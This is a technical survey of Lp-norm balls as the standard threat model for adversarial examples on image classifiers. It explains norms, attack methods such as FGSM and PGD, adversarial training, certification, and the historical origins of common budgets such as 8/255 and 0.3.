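# Lp-norm balls as the standard threat model for adversarial examples, and the case against them

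## Images as vectors and attacks as bounded changes

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system give a wrong answer. In image recognition, an attacker usually shifts a photograph's pixel values slightly, so that a person still sees a frog but the program answers "truck". Research on such examples in neural networks dates from 2013. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defences, puts the literature at more than 3,000 papers.

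In most of that work, the attacker starts from an ordinary image and may change it by at most a fixed amount. Researchers measure the change with a mathematical norm of the difference between the original and altered images. The changes this limit allows depend on how a computer stores an image.

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each one is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs of ten kinds of thing. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes each 32 by 32 pixel picture as a list of 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green and 1,024 blue, which makes 3,072 in total. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A list of *d* numbers is a vector, or a point in a space of *d* dimensions, so we can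 measure the distance between two images of the same size.

A classifier is a function that takes an image vector and returns a label. A neural network computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. The true label is the class that people assign to the image, which may not be the one the network picks. An untargeted attacker wants the network to return any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "truck".

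### Measuring the size of a change

Let δ be the list of differences between the altered image and the original, one entry per value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for its size:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2, it is Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the L∞ norm is the largest absolute change. L0 is the number of entries that changed. It is called a norm but strictly isn't one. Doubling every entry of a vector must double its norm, but the number of changed entries stays the same. Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels, while the table below counts altered values, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds one to their count and three to the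 table's.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image (values from 0 to 1) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every value by 2.3/255 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| 100 values by 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| One value by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The norm determines which of the first two rows is the larger change. Under L∞, turning one value from black to full brightness is about 32 times as large a change as shifting the whole picture by 8/255, but under L2 it is smaller. The last three rows have the same L2 length but would hardly look alike.

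If every one of *d* values changes by ε, the change has an L2 length of ε√d and an L1 length of εd. For CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55.4, and multiplying by 8/255 gives the 1.74 in the table. The L2 length increases with image size, so changing every value by 8/255 gives 0.88 on MNIST and about 12.2 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A bound such as 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm, the scale of the values and the size of the image.

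*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) used this conversion to compare attacks on programs that play Atari games from the screen image. The input was four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. An L∞ limit of 0.001 often cut a program's score by half or more, even though the altered frames were identical to the originals when rounded back to 256 brightness levels. The matching L1 limit is 0.001 × 28,224, which is enough to move about 28 values from one end of the scale to the other. In Pong, the most effective attack within that limit painted a fake ball below the real one. At equal ε, the L1 attacks lowered scores the most, and anyone watching the screen could see the changes.

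### The ball and the threat model

The set of all images within distance ε of a given image is a ball, and its radius ε is the attacker's budget:

$$B_p(x,\varepsilon) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

Only the L2 ball is round. The L∞ ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, because each value may change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) also requires the altered values to stay between 0 and 1, so a black pixel can only get lighter.

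On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, which Croce and colleagues adopted from earlier papers. Neither ball contains the other. The L2 ball allows a single value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ limit. The corners of the L∞ ball are at an L2 distance of 1.74 from the original image, three and a half times the L2 limit. A classifier that withstands every change in one ball is therefore not guaranteed to withstand those in the other.

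The ball is one part of a threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, uses this three-part division, and the official taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks in much the same way. The standard model for images assumes that the attacker knows everything, including the network's internal parameters, because security engineers have long assumed that an enemy will learn how a system works. But it tightly limits what the attacker can do. The attacker is given an image from the test set and can edit its pixel values directly, but the result must stay inside the ball.

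A threat model has to limit how much an attacker can change the image. Otherwise the attacker could replace the frog with a photograph of a truck, and "truck" would be the correct answer. Carlini and colleagues add that, as a matter of science more than security, a claim of robustness is falsifiable only if it specifies the attacks it covers. If the limit is an Lp ball, one altered image inside it that the model misclassifies is a counterexample that anyone can check.

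Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, defines an adversarial example as a point x′ within distance ε of x for which the classifier's answer differs from y, the true label of x. The classifier's answer on the altered image is therefore compared with the original image's label, without anyone relabelling the altered image.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the two kinds of defence

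Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly at every point of the ball. The ball includes the unaltered image, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Out of 10,000 test images, the model labels roughly 1,830 correctly when they are unaltered but incorrectly when they are attacked.

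Nobody can try every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, and Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is intractable in general (NP-hard even for single-layer networks). In practice, "the worst change" means the worst one an attack algorithm found. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. A stronger attack can lower it, and a weak or badly tuned one makes a model look safer than it is. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each of which runs only on the images where the earlier attacks failed.

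Adversarial training is the main practical defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state its aim as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The inner part is the attack, which searches for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the altered images. For each training image, the algorithm starts at a random point in the ball, then repeatedly nudges every value in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back if it has left the ball. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps of 2/255 each. The algorithm then adjusts the network's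 parameters to lower the loss on the altered image.

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under the strongest attack they ran on it at 8/255, and 87.3% of clean images. With normal training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images. This loss of clean accuracy has persisted. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models at this budget with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

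Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. Zhao defines a certificate as a proof that the classifier gives the same answer at every point of the ball around a given image. One way to get a certificate is to compute, layer by layer, bounds on the scores the network could produce anywhere in the ball. If the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bound for every other class, no attack inside the ball can work, whether known or unknown.

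Another method, randomized smoothing, runs the classifier on many copies of the image with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. If the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up at most $p_B$, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, R comes to about 0.32. More noise can buy a larger radius, but too much of it drowns the picture.

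Certificates give lower bounds on robust accuracy, and these are often loose because a method can fail to prove robustness that exists. A certificate also proves only that the model's label stays the same throughout the ball. That label may be wrong, so published certified accuracies count only the images that the model also labels correctly.

### Two questions about the same attack

So far the budget has come first and the attack second. The fixed-budget question is how bad the worst change within ε can be. Carlini and Wagner asked it the other way round, as the earliest work on adversarial examples had done: what is the smallest change that fools the model? In symbols, the minimum-distance question is

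$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \ne y$$

with no ε anywhere, where f(x′) is the classifier's answer. (A targeted version asks for f(x′) to equal a chosen wrong class.) The result for a whole test set is a mean or median distance.

Minimum distances contain more information than a result at one fixed budget. Suppose a model misclassifies one of four unmodified test images, and the smallest L∞ changes that fool it on the other three are 3/255, 6/255 and 12/255. Its clean accuracy is 75%, and its robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 4/255 and 25% at 8/255. Cinà and colleagues plot this as a curve that starts at clean accuracy when ε is zero and falls as the budget grows. A fixed-budget result is one point on that curve. Two models can have the same robust accuracy at 8/255 but very different robust accuracy at 4/255, and a leaderboard that uses a single budget will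 not show the difference.

Distances are easy to convert into results for a fixed budget. *σ-zero* (2024), which presents an attack that alters as few values as it can, does this by discarding every result that needs more than k altered values. Converting in the other direction requires a new search at each of many budgets. Most robustness results are still reported for a fixed budget now, because adversarial training needs an ε to train against and leaderboards need one to rank by.

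### From the ball to security

Papers on adversarial examples often spend only a sentence or two on why robustness in a ball should matter to anyone who runs a classifier. Together, their reasons form an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Images in the ball keep their true label. Croce and colleagues say that researchers choose the allowed changes so that this holds. Without it, robust accuracy would penalise a model for noticing that a picture had really become something else.
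2. Images in the ball look unchanged. Mądry and colleagues want the allowed set to capture perceptual similarity, and take the L∞ ball as a natural candidate while calling for better ones. This asks for more than the first premise, since a photograph with a strong green tint looks different and still shows a frog.
3. Robustness in the ball covers the other changes an attacker could make, or extends to them. Either the attacker has nothing useful to do outside the ball, or a model that has learned to withstand small pixel changes also withstands rotations, new colours and stickers.
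4. Attackers need to go unnoticed. Huang and colleagues describe the limit on size as a way to make the change less noticeable to a human observer, which matters only if somebody is looking and would react.
5. So robustness in the ball is security. Mądry and colleagues came close to this when they wrote of "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary", although their formal guarantee covers only the attacks that the chosen set allows.

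Few researchers would accept the whole argument. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp changes "necessary but not sufficient". Carlini and colleagues, who include Mądry, reject the third premise. They argue that robustness in the ball does not imply robustness under more realistic threat models, but that a model which fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers as well.

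## Why the L∞, L2 and L0 norms became standard

The choice of norms goes back to a few papers from 2013 to 2017, which used different norms for different reasons. Some of those reasons had nothing to do with how an image looks.

### The first two attacks

Two groups developed gradient-based attacks at about the same time. Goodfellow (2018) calls the work concurrent in notes to a set of lecture slides, though the group from computer security published first.

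Biggio, Corona and colleagues were mainly concerned with malware. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013), they attacked classifiers that tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting about 100 keywords in the file's structure. The attacker wants a malicious file to pass as harmless, and they limited how far the altered file could be from the original. They argued that the right distance measure depends on the application, because it should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. A spammer, for instance, can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning.

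For PDFs they used the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes in keyword counts, because it equals the number of keywords the attacker has to add. They didn't let the attacker lower any count, since removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file while adding one is easy. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear classifier almost always evaded it with 5 to 10 additions.

They used the same norm in a demonstration on handwritten digits. The attacker could change a "3" by 5,000 grey levels in total, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. The digit did not have to look untouched. In one version they pulled the attack towards typical examples of a "7", and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

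The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), was studying how neural networks generalise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they tested the common assumption that a good network should still give the right answer within some small radius of a training image, because imperceptible changes don't normally alter what a picture shows. They searched for the smallest L2 change that produced a chosen wrong label.

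"Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives no reason for preferring L2, and the assumption it tests can be stated the same way with any norm. The squared L2 norm is smooth, which suits the general-purpose optimiser used in the paper, but the paper doesn't give this as a reason.

Szegedy and colleagues reported the size of a change as its L2 length divided by the square root of the number of values, which gives a typical change per value. For 64 photographs and the image network AlexNet, the average was 0.0065, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels. On MNIST, changes of about 0.06 per value brought two small networks' accuracy to zero. The direction of a change mattered far more than its length, since the classifier still got 51% of the digits right under random noise about 16 times as strong, which made them hardly readable.

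### Sensor precision, pixel counts and a rebuttal

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an argument for using the L∞ norm on images. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits and so discard anything smaller than 1/255 of the range. If every value changes by less than the precision of the sensor or the file, the equipment would have discarded the difference, so the classifier's output should not change. This condition limits each value separately, as an L∞ bound does. An L2 or L1 bound can't express it, because either one lets a single value change by more if the others change by less.

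The argument from sensor precision works well for very small budgets. Goodfellow and colleagues followed it in their best-known example, where the change to a photograph was the size of the smallest bit. On MNIST they allowed changes of 0.25, more than 60 brightness levels, so they needed another justification. They pointed out that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Sensor precision was therefore a reason to adopt the norm, but it doesn't justify the larger budgets that researchers later used with it.

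*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) instead used the L0 measure, which counts altered pixels. Its attack estimates how much brightening each pair of pixels would raise the target class's score and lower the scores of the others. It turns the best pair up to full brightness and repeats. On MNIST this produced the chosen wrong digit 97.1% of the time, and the successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784.

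Papernot and colleagues argued for making few changes on grounds close to Biggio's. They expected this to make attacks much easier on inputs such as malware, which are harder to alter than images. They also showed original and altered images of digits to 349 people online. Participants correctly read 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed. The study did not measure whether participants noticed the changed pixels.

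Carlini and Wagner then built one attack each for L0, L2 and L∞ to refute defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first and had reportedly cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%. All three attacks succeeded on every image tested. Carlini and Wagner chose these norms because most earlier work had used one of them and the defence's designers had claimed security under two.

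Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it, and they declined to say which was best. They credited Goodfellow with the view that L∞ is the optimal metric, but the paper they cited for this is not the 2014 one, which makes only the narrower argument from precision. They also hoped that designers of new defences would adopt their attacks as a benchmark. Anyone who did so adopted their three norms too, which did not include L1, the norm that had suited PDF keywords.

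### The best step against a linear classifier

The norms also make the mathematics easy. Take a classifier that computes a linear score from *n* input values, g(x) = w·x + b, and answers according to its sign. Adding δ to the image changes the score by w·δ, whatever the image is. The attacker's whole problem is to make w·δ as large as possible within the budget (or as negative as possible, which only flips the signs). The largest gain for a budget of 1 is called the dual norm of w:

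$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

With a budget of ε, the gain is ε times the dual norm. Each of the usual balls has a simple solution.

- Under L∞, every value may move by ε independently of the others. The term wᵢδᵢ is at most ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches this by setting δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). The terms add up to ε‖w‖₁.
- Under L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives w·δ ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points in the same direction as w. The best change is εw/‖w‖₂, and the gain is ε‖w‖₂.
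- Under L1, each unit of change to value *i* gains |wᵢ|. The attacker therefore spends the whole budget on the value with the largest weight and gains ε‖w‖∞.

In general, the dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. With three weights, w = (3, −2, 1), and ε = 0.1, the results are:

| Norm of the budget | Best change | Gain in the score | Dual norm of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | L1, equal to 6 |
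| L2 | (0.080, −0.053, 0.027) | 0.374 | L2, equal to 3.74 |
| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.3 | L∞, equal to 3 |

L0 is not a norm and has no dual, but the best attack is still easy to find. The attacker calculates how much changing each value within the range from 0 to 1 could raise the score, then changes the *k* values that could raise it the most.

The choice of norm thus determines what an attack looks like. *Wild Patterns*, a 2017 review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, describes distance limits on images as a way to get either dense or sparse attacks. Biggio's PDF attack was sparse. Against a linear classifier, it kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", until the count reached its cap, then moved on to the keyword with the next largest weight.

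The same algebra helps explain why L1 attacks reduced the performance of Huang and colleagues' Atari-playing agents the most. At the converted budgets of ε√d for L2 and εd for L1, the L∞ cube fits inside the L2 ball, which fits inside the L1 ball, so the best L1 attack against a linear score is at least as strong as the best L2 or L∞ attack.

### Why many small changes add up

If the *n* weights have an average absolute size of *m*, then ‖w‖₁ = mn, and the best L∞ attack shifts the score by εmn. If m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the shift is about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and about 47 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear model can have adversarial examples whenever its input has enough dimensions, and they suspected that neural networks were vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

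Random noise has a much smaller effect than a worst-case perturbation of the same size. If every weight has size m and each value moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is εm√n. For CIFAR-10, that is about 55 times smaller than the worst case, which fits Szegedy's finding that strong noise did less harm than a weak attack.

The gain's growth in proportion to *n* depends on the norm as well as the model. With weights of equal size and a fixed ε, the gain is εm√n under L2. Under L1 it is εm, regardless of how many values the image has.

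In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected to the conclusion about dimensions. They pointed out that the attack's effect w·δ grows with *n*, but so does the ordinary score w·x, so their ratio stays the same. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier on each version. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The altered digits looked much the same at both sizes.

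They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The right half of each image was black in one class and white in the other, and the left half was always noise. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so moving an image towards the other class turned its right half grey, which people would also see as halfway between the two classes.

Tanay and Griffin objected only mildly to the L∞ norm, calling it "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". A change of ε to the top left pixel has the same L∞ size as a change of ε to every pixel, but people see the second as much larger because the number of altered pixels also matters to them. Tanay and Griffin used L2 for this reason, but added that the choice of norm had little practical importance except in setting the direction of the attack. The formulas above suggest that this effect on direction matters a lot.

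### From one step to many

A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss changes almost as if it were, with the gradient in the role of w. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to turn the L∞ solution into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient computation per image, whereas Szegedy's search solved an optimisation problem for each one. On a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, where the method finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the L∞ bound, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

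The speed made adversarial training practical. For a linear classifier with labels y = ±1 and the usual logistic loss, the inner search even disappears, because the worst case has a formula:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L = \log\left(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)}\right)$$

Training against the attack is then ordinary training with every margin reduced by ε‖w‖₁. For deeper networks, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mix of clean images and attacked ones, giving each attacked image the label of its original. This cut an MNIST network's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%.

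One step is a crude attack on a curved function. The many-step search used in adversarial training is called projected gradient descent. If Π stands for the projection, which moves an image back to the nearest point of the ball, each step is:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and the sign belongs to the L∞ version. An L2 attack steps along the scaled gradient instead.

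The projection has to be fast because the algorithm repeats it at every step. For L∞, it clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For L2, it multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε. L1 takes more computation because the projection shrinks every entry towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, and the algorithm has to compute the amount that makes the absolute values sum to ε. With ε = 0.1, the change (0.3, −0.1, 0.05) becomes (0.1, −0.1, 0.05) under L∞, roughly (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) under L2 and (0.1, 0, 0) under L1.

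For L0, the projection keeps the *k* largest changes and drops the rest. That is simple too, but the set of allowed changes is not convex. If the limit is one pixel, an attack may change either the first pixel or the second, but the average of those two attacks changes both. Small gradient steps work badly in such a set.

Mądry and colleagues gave these methods their common framework in 2017. Their min-max objective works with any set of allowed changes. They called the L∞ ball a "natural notion" of an allowed change, citing Goodfellow's paper, and left better measures to future research.

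Their own contribution was evidence that the inner search is manageable. For each of several images, they ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points in the cube. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network trained to withstand projected gradient descent would withstand the others too. The experiments covered L∞ cubes, so a researcher who used a different set in the objective would have to gather that evidence again.

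### Why proofs favour the same sets

Dual norms also give certificates. A change within the ball can lower a linear score by at most ε‖w‖\*, so a score greater than that will stay positive.

Bounding a network's output takes more steps, and the L∞ cube is especially convenient here because it gives each input value its own interval. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum, so its value must lie within ε‖w‖₁ of its value on the original image. The usual activation functions turn one interval into another, so the calculation can be repeated at the next layer. The resulting bounds are valid but often loose, because they treat each neuron as if it could reach its worst value independently. If two neurons copy the same pixel and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but the intervals allow anything from −2ε to 2ε.

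L2 suits randomized smoothing because Gaussian noise, like the L2 ball, is the same in every direction. Nobody has a comparable mathematical description of the set of all images that people would call the same picture, and a proof about that set would first need one.

### From habit to leaderboard

By 2020 the field's most urgent problem was that defences kept failing after publication. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) blamed evaluations that used badly tuned attacks, and introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size, starting at 2ε, the full width of the ball, and halving it when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest successful change, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. Croce and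 Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

Their definition of an attack allows any distance, but they used Lp distances because these were the most popular for images, and noted that the projection has a closed form for L2 and L∞. By then it was hard to separate the norms' popularity from their convenience, since each new tool made the norms it supported easier to use.

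RobustBench used the tool to rank models later that year. Croce and colleagues began with L∞ and L2 "since they are the most studied settings in the literature". They tested each model under the threat model its designers had trained it for. This is fair to the designers, but a high rank is evidence only about the ball used in training. The rules excluded models with random components, zero gradients or an internal optimisation loop, because these features often make standard attacks fail without making the model safer. The benchmark also left out certified lower bounds.

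Croce and colleagues knew the criticisms and described their leaderboard as open to extension. They listed rotations, colour changes and other threat models closer to human perception as an active area of research. They also ranked models on naturally occurring image corruptions, although those tests involve no attacker.

The norm-based part of RobustBench has hardly broadened since. Of the 186 adversarially trained models Bunzel counted on its four norm tracks in 2026, 166 were under L∞, 20 under L2 and none under L0. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely adopted framework of its kind.

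The leaderboard also supplies ready-made models to researchers studying other questions. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares robust models with people, and all four networks that generated its images were L∞-trained at 4/255. Two of those four and 17 other models in the comparison came from RobustBench. For ImageNet, the large photograph collection these networks learned from, Bunzel lists only one norm track, L∞.

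## Where 8/255, 0.3 and the other budgets come from

The usual L∞ budgets, which set the radius of the ball, go back to a handful of papers from 2014 to 2017. Those papers gave a reason for only two of the values, 0.25 on MNIST and 16/255 on ImageNet.

### MNIST: from 0.25 to 0.3

Goodfellow and colleagues defended their MNIST budget of 0.25 in a footnote. They argued that because nearly every pixel is either ink or no ink, a classifier should be able to handle changes within a range of width 0.5, from 0.25 below a pixel's value to 0.25 above it. Even if a blank pixel rises from 0 to 0.25 and a fully inked one falls from 1 to 0.75, the two still differ by half the scale.

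The footnote gives no reason for choosing a width of 0.5 rather than 0.4 or 0.8. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, any budget below 0.5 would keep the inked pixels brighter than the blank ones. Above 0.5, an attacker can turn any digit into a uniformly grey square, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Near-binary pixels therefore limit the budget to 0.5, and 0.25 is half of that. The only support for 0.25 in particular is the remark that people can still read the digits.

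Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for their own MNIST network and gave no reason. The footnote doesn't cover this value, because 0.3 in either direction makes a range of width 0.6. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already reported results for an MNIST classifier at seven budgets from 0.05 to 0.5, including 0.3. They singled out 0.3 only because a side effect peaked there, with the pattern of the attack revealing the true label on 79 of 10,000 test digits. Mądry and colleagues cite this paper, but not for their budget.

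Mądry's lab then ran a public contest to attack its MNIST network, again with a budget of 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, complained that this limit discouraged attacks designed for other norms. The contest also gave later researchers a practical reason to use 0.3, since they could compare a new defence with Mądry's network only at the same budget.

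### Photographs: 16/255, 8/255 and 4/255

The ImageNet budget of 16 brightness levels comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone to see whether the attack survived. They first attacked an ImageNet classifier digitally, with budgets from 2 to 128 levels out of 255. At the top of that range, the one-step attack made pictures unrecognisable even to people. They limited all further experiments to 16 because people would see such changes as slight noise at most, and attacks within that limit already caused plenty of errors. They cited no experiment on human vision to support the first reason.

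The same three researchers worked at Google Brain, which organised a contest on attacks and defences at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017. The organisers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence on 5,000 new images (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which presents the winning attacks, they set budgets between 4 and 16. The team behind the winning defence trained it on 14 kinds of attack, all with a budget of 16 (*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, 2017).

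*CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper from a later contest, gives the same range of 4 to 16 and says the limit was meant to keep the changes visually imperceptible. That is a stronger claim than the 2016 one, which allowed for visible noise. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) also used 16 on ImageNet, written as 16/256.

The 8/255 budget for CIFAR-10 traces back to Mądry and colleagues, who again gave no reason for their choice. About half a year earlier, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* had tested ImageNet networks at 2, 4, 8 and 16. Those values look like a convenient series of doublings, and Mądry and colleagues may have taken 8 from it, but they don't say so. The RobustBench leaderboard later adopted 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which made it the standard budget for comparing defenses on that dataset.

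The now common ImageNet budget of 4/255 belongs to the same series and was the smallest budget in the contest's range. It isn't clear who first made it a standard for robust training, or why. The difficulty of robust training on ImageNet may have played a part. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an ImageNet network on many-step attacks but saw no benefit, and they suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

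### L2 and L0 budgets

The origins of the L2 budgets are even less well documented. Spread evenly over the image, RobustBench's 0.5 on CIFAR-10 comes to 2.3 brightness levels per value. An L2 budget of 3 on a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values, comes to about 2. The two budgets are therefore similar per value, though this may be a coincidence. An attacker could instead concentrate the change, using the budget of 3 to switch nine values from black to full brightness.

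Other papers have used quite different L2 budgets. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p \geq 1$*, certified networks at L2 budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 2/255. They chose these values to be "consistent with previous literature". A network that is robust to L1 and L∞ changes should also withstand L2 changes up to roughly √(ε₁ε∞), so they picked L1 budgets that put this figure slightly above their L2 budgets. On MNIST, an L1 budget of 1 gives √(1 × 0.1), or about 0.32.

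*Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (Pasque, Teska and colleagues, 2024) uses L2 budgets of 2.8 on MNIST and 0.87 on CIFAR-10. These match the ε√d conversion of its L∞ budgets, 0.1 and 4/255. The L2 budgets in these two papers differ by a factor of about nine for the same dataset.

In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used an L2 budget of 1.5 and an L0 budget of 12 pixels but did not explain either choice. Papernot's 2015 study, which tested how well people could read altered digits, had set its limit at 14.29% of the pixels, or about 112. No L0 budget has become standard since.

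| Budget | Early use | Reason given | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 0.25, MNIST | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Pixels are nearly binary, and people can read the digits | Gave way to 0.3 |
| L∞ 0.3, MNIST | *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016, as one of seven values; Mądry and colleagues, 2017, as the main budget | None | Mądry's contest; Tramèr and colleagues; Schott and colleagues |
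| L∞ 8/255, CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | RobustBench |
| L∞ 16/255, ImageNet | *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, 2016 | Slight noise at most, and attacks already succeed | NIPS 2017 contest; Tramèr and colleagues |
| L∞ 4/255, ImageNet | *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016, as one of four values | None | Robust ImageNet networks |
| L2 0.5, CIFAR-10 | Not established | None found | RobustBench |
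| L2 3, ImageNet | Not established | None found | Robust ImageNet networks |
| L0 12 pixels, MNIST | Schott and colleagues, 2018 | None | No common standard |

### Far above the precision of an image file

Goodfellow's argument from sensor precision supports budgets only up to 1/255. The L∞ budgets in the table are 4 and 16 times that size on ImageNet, 8 times on CIFAR-10, and 64 and then 76.5 times on MNIST.

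Rounding is a practical reason to go somewhat above 1/255. Kurakin and colleagues note in their contest report that an attack that looks for the smallest possible change can sometimes fail because saving the image with 8 bits per value erases the change. An attacker who has to upload an ordinary image file therefore needs changes large enough to survive rounding. This supports a budget of one or two levels, but it doesn't explain the choice of 8.

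### Three scales for the same number

Papers also write budgets in different units, often without saying which. Mądry and colleagues give ε as 0.3 for MNIST, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and as 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255. The MNIST budget is therefore nearly ten times as large.

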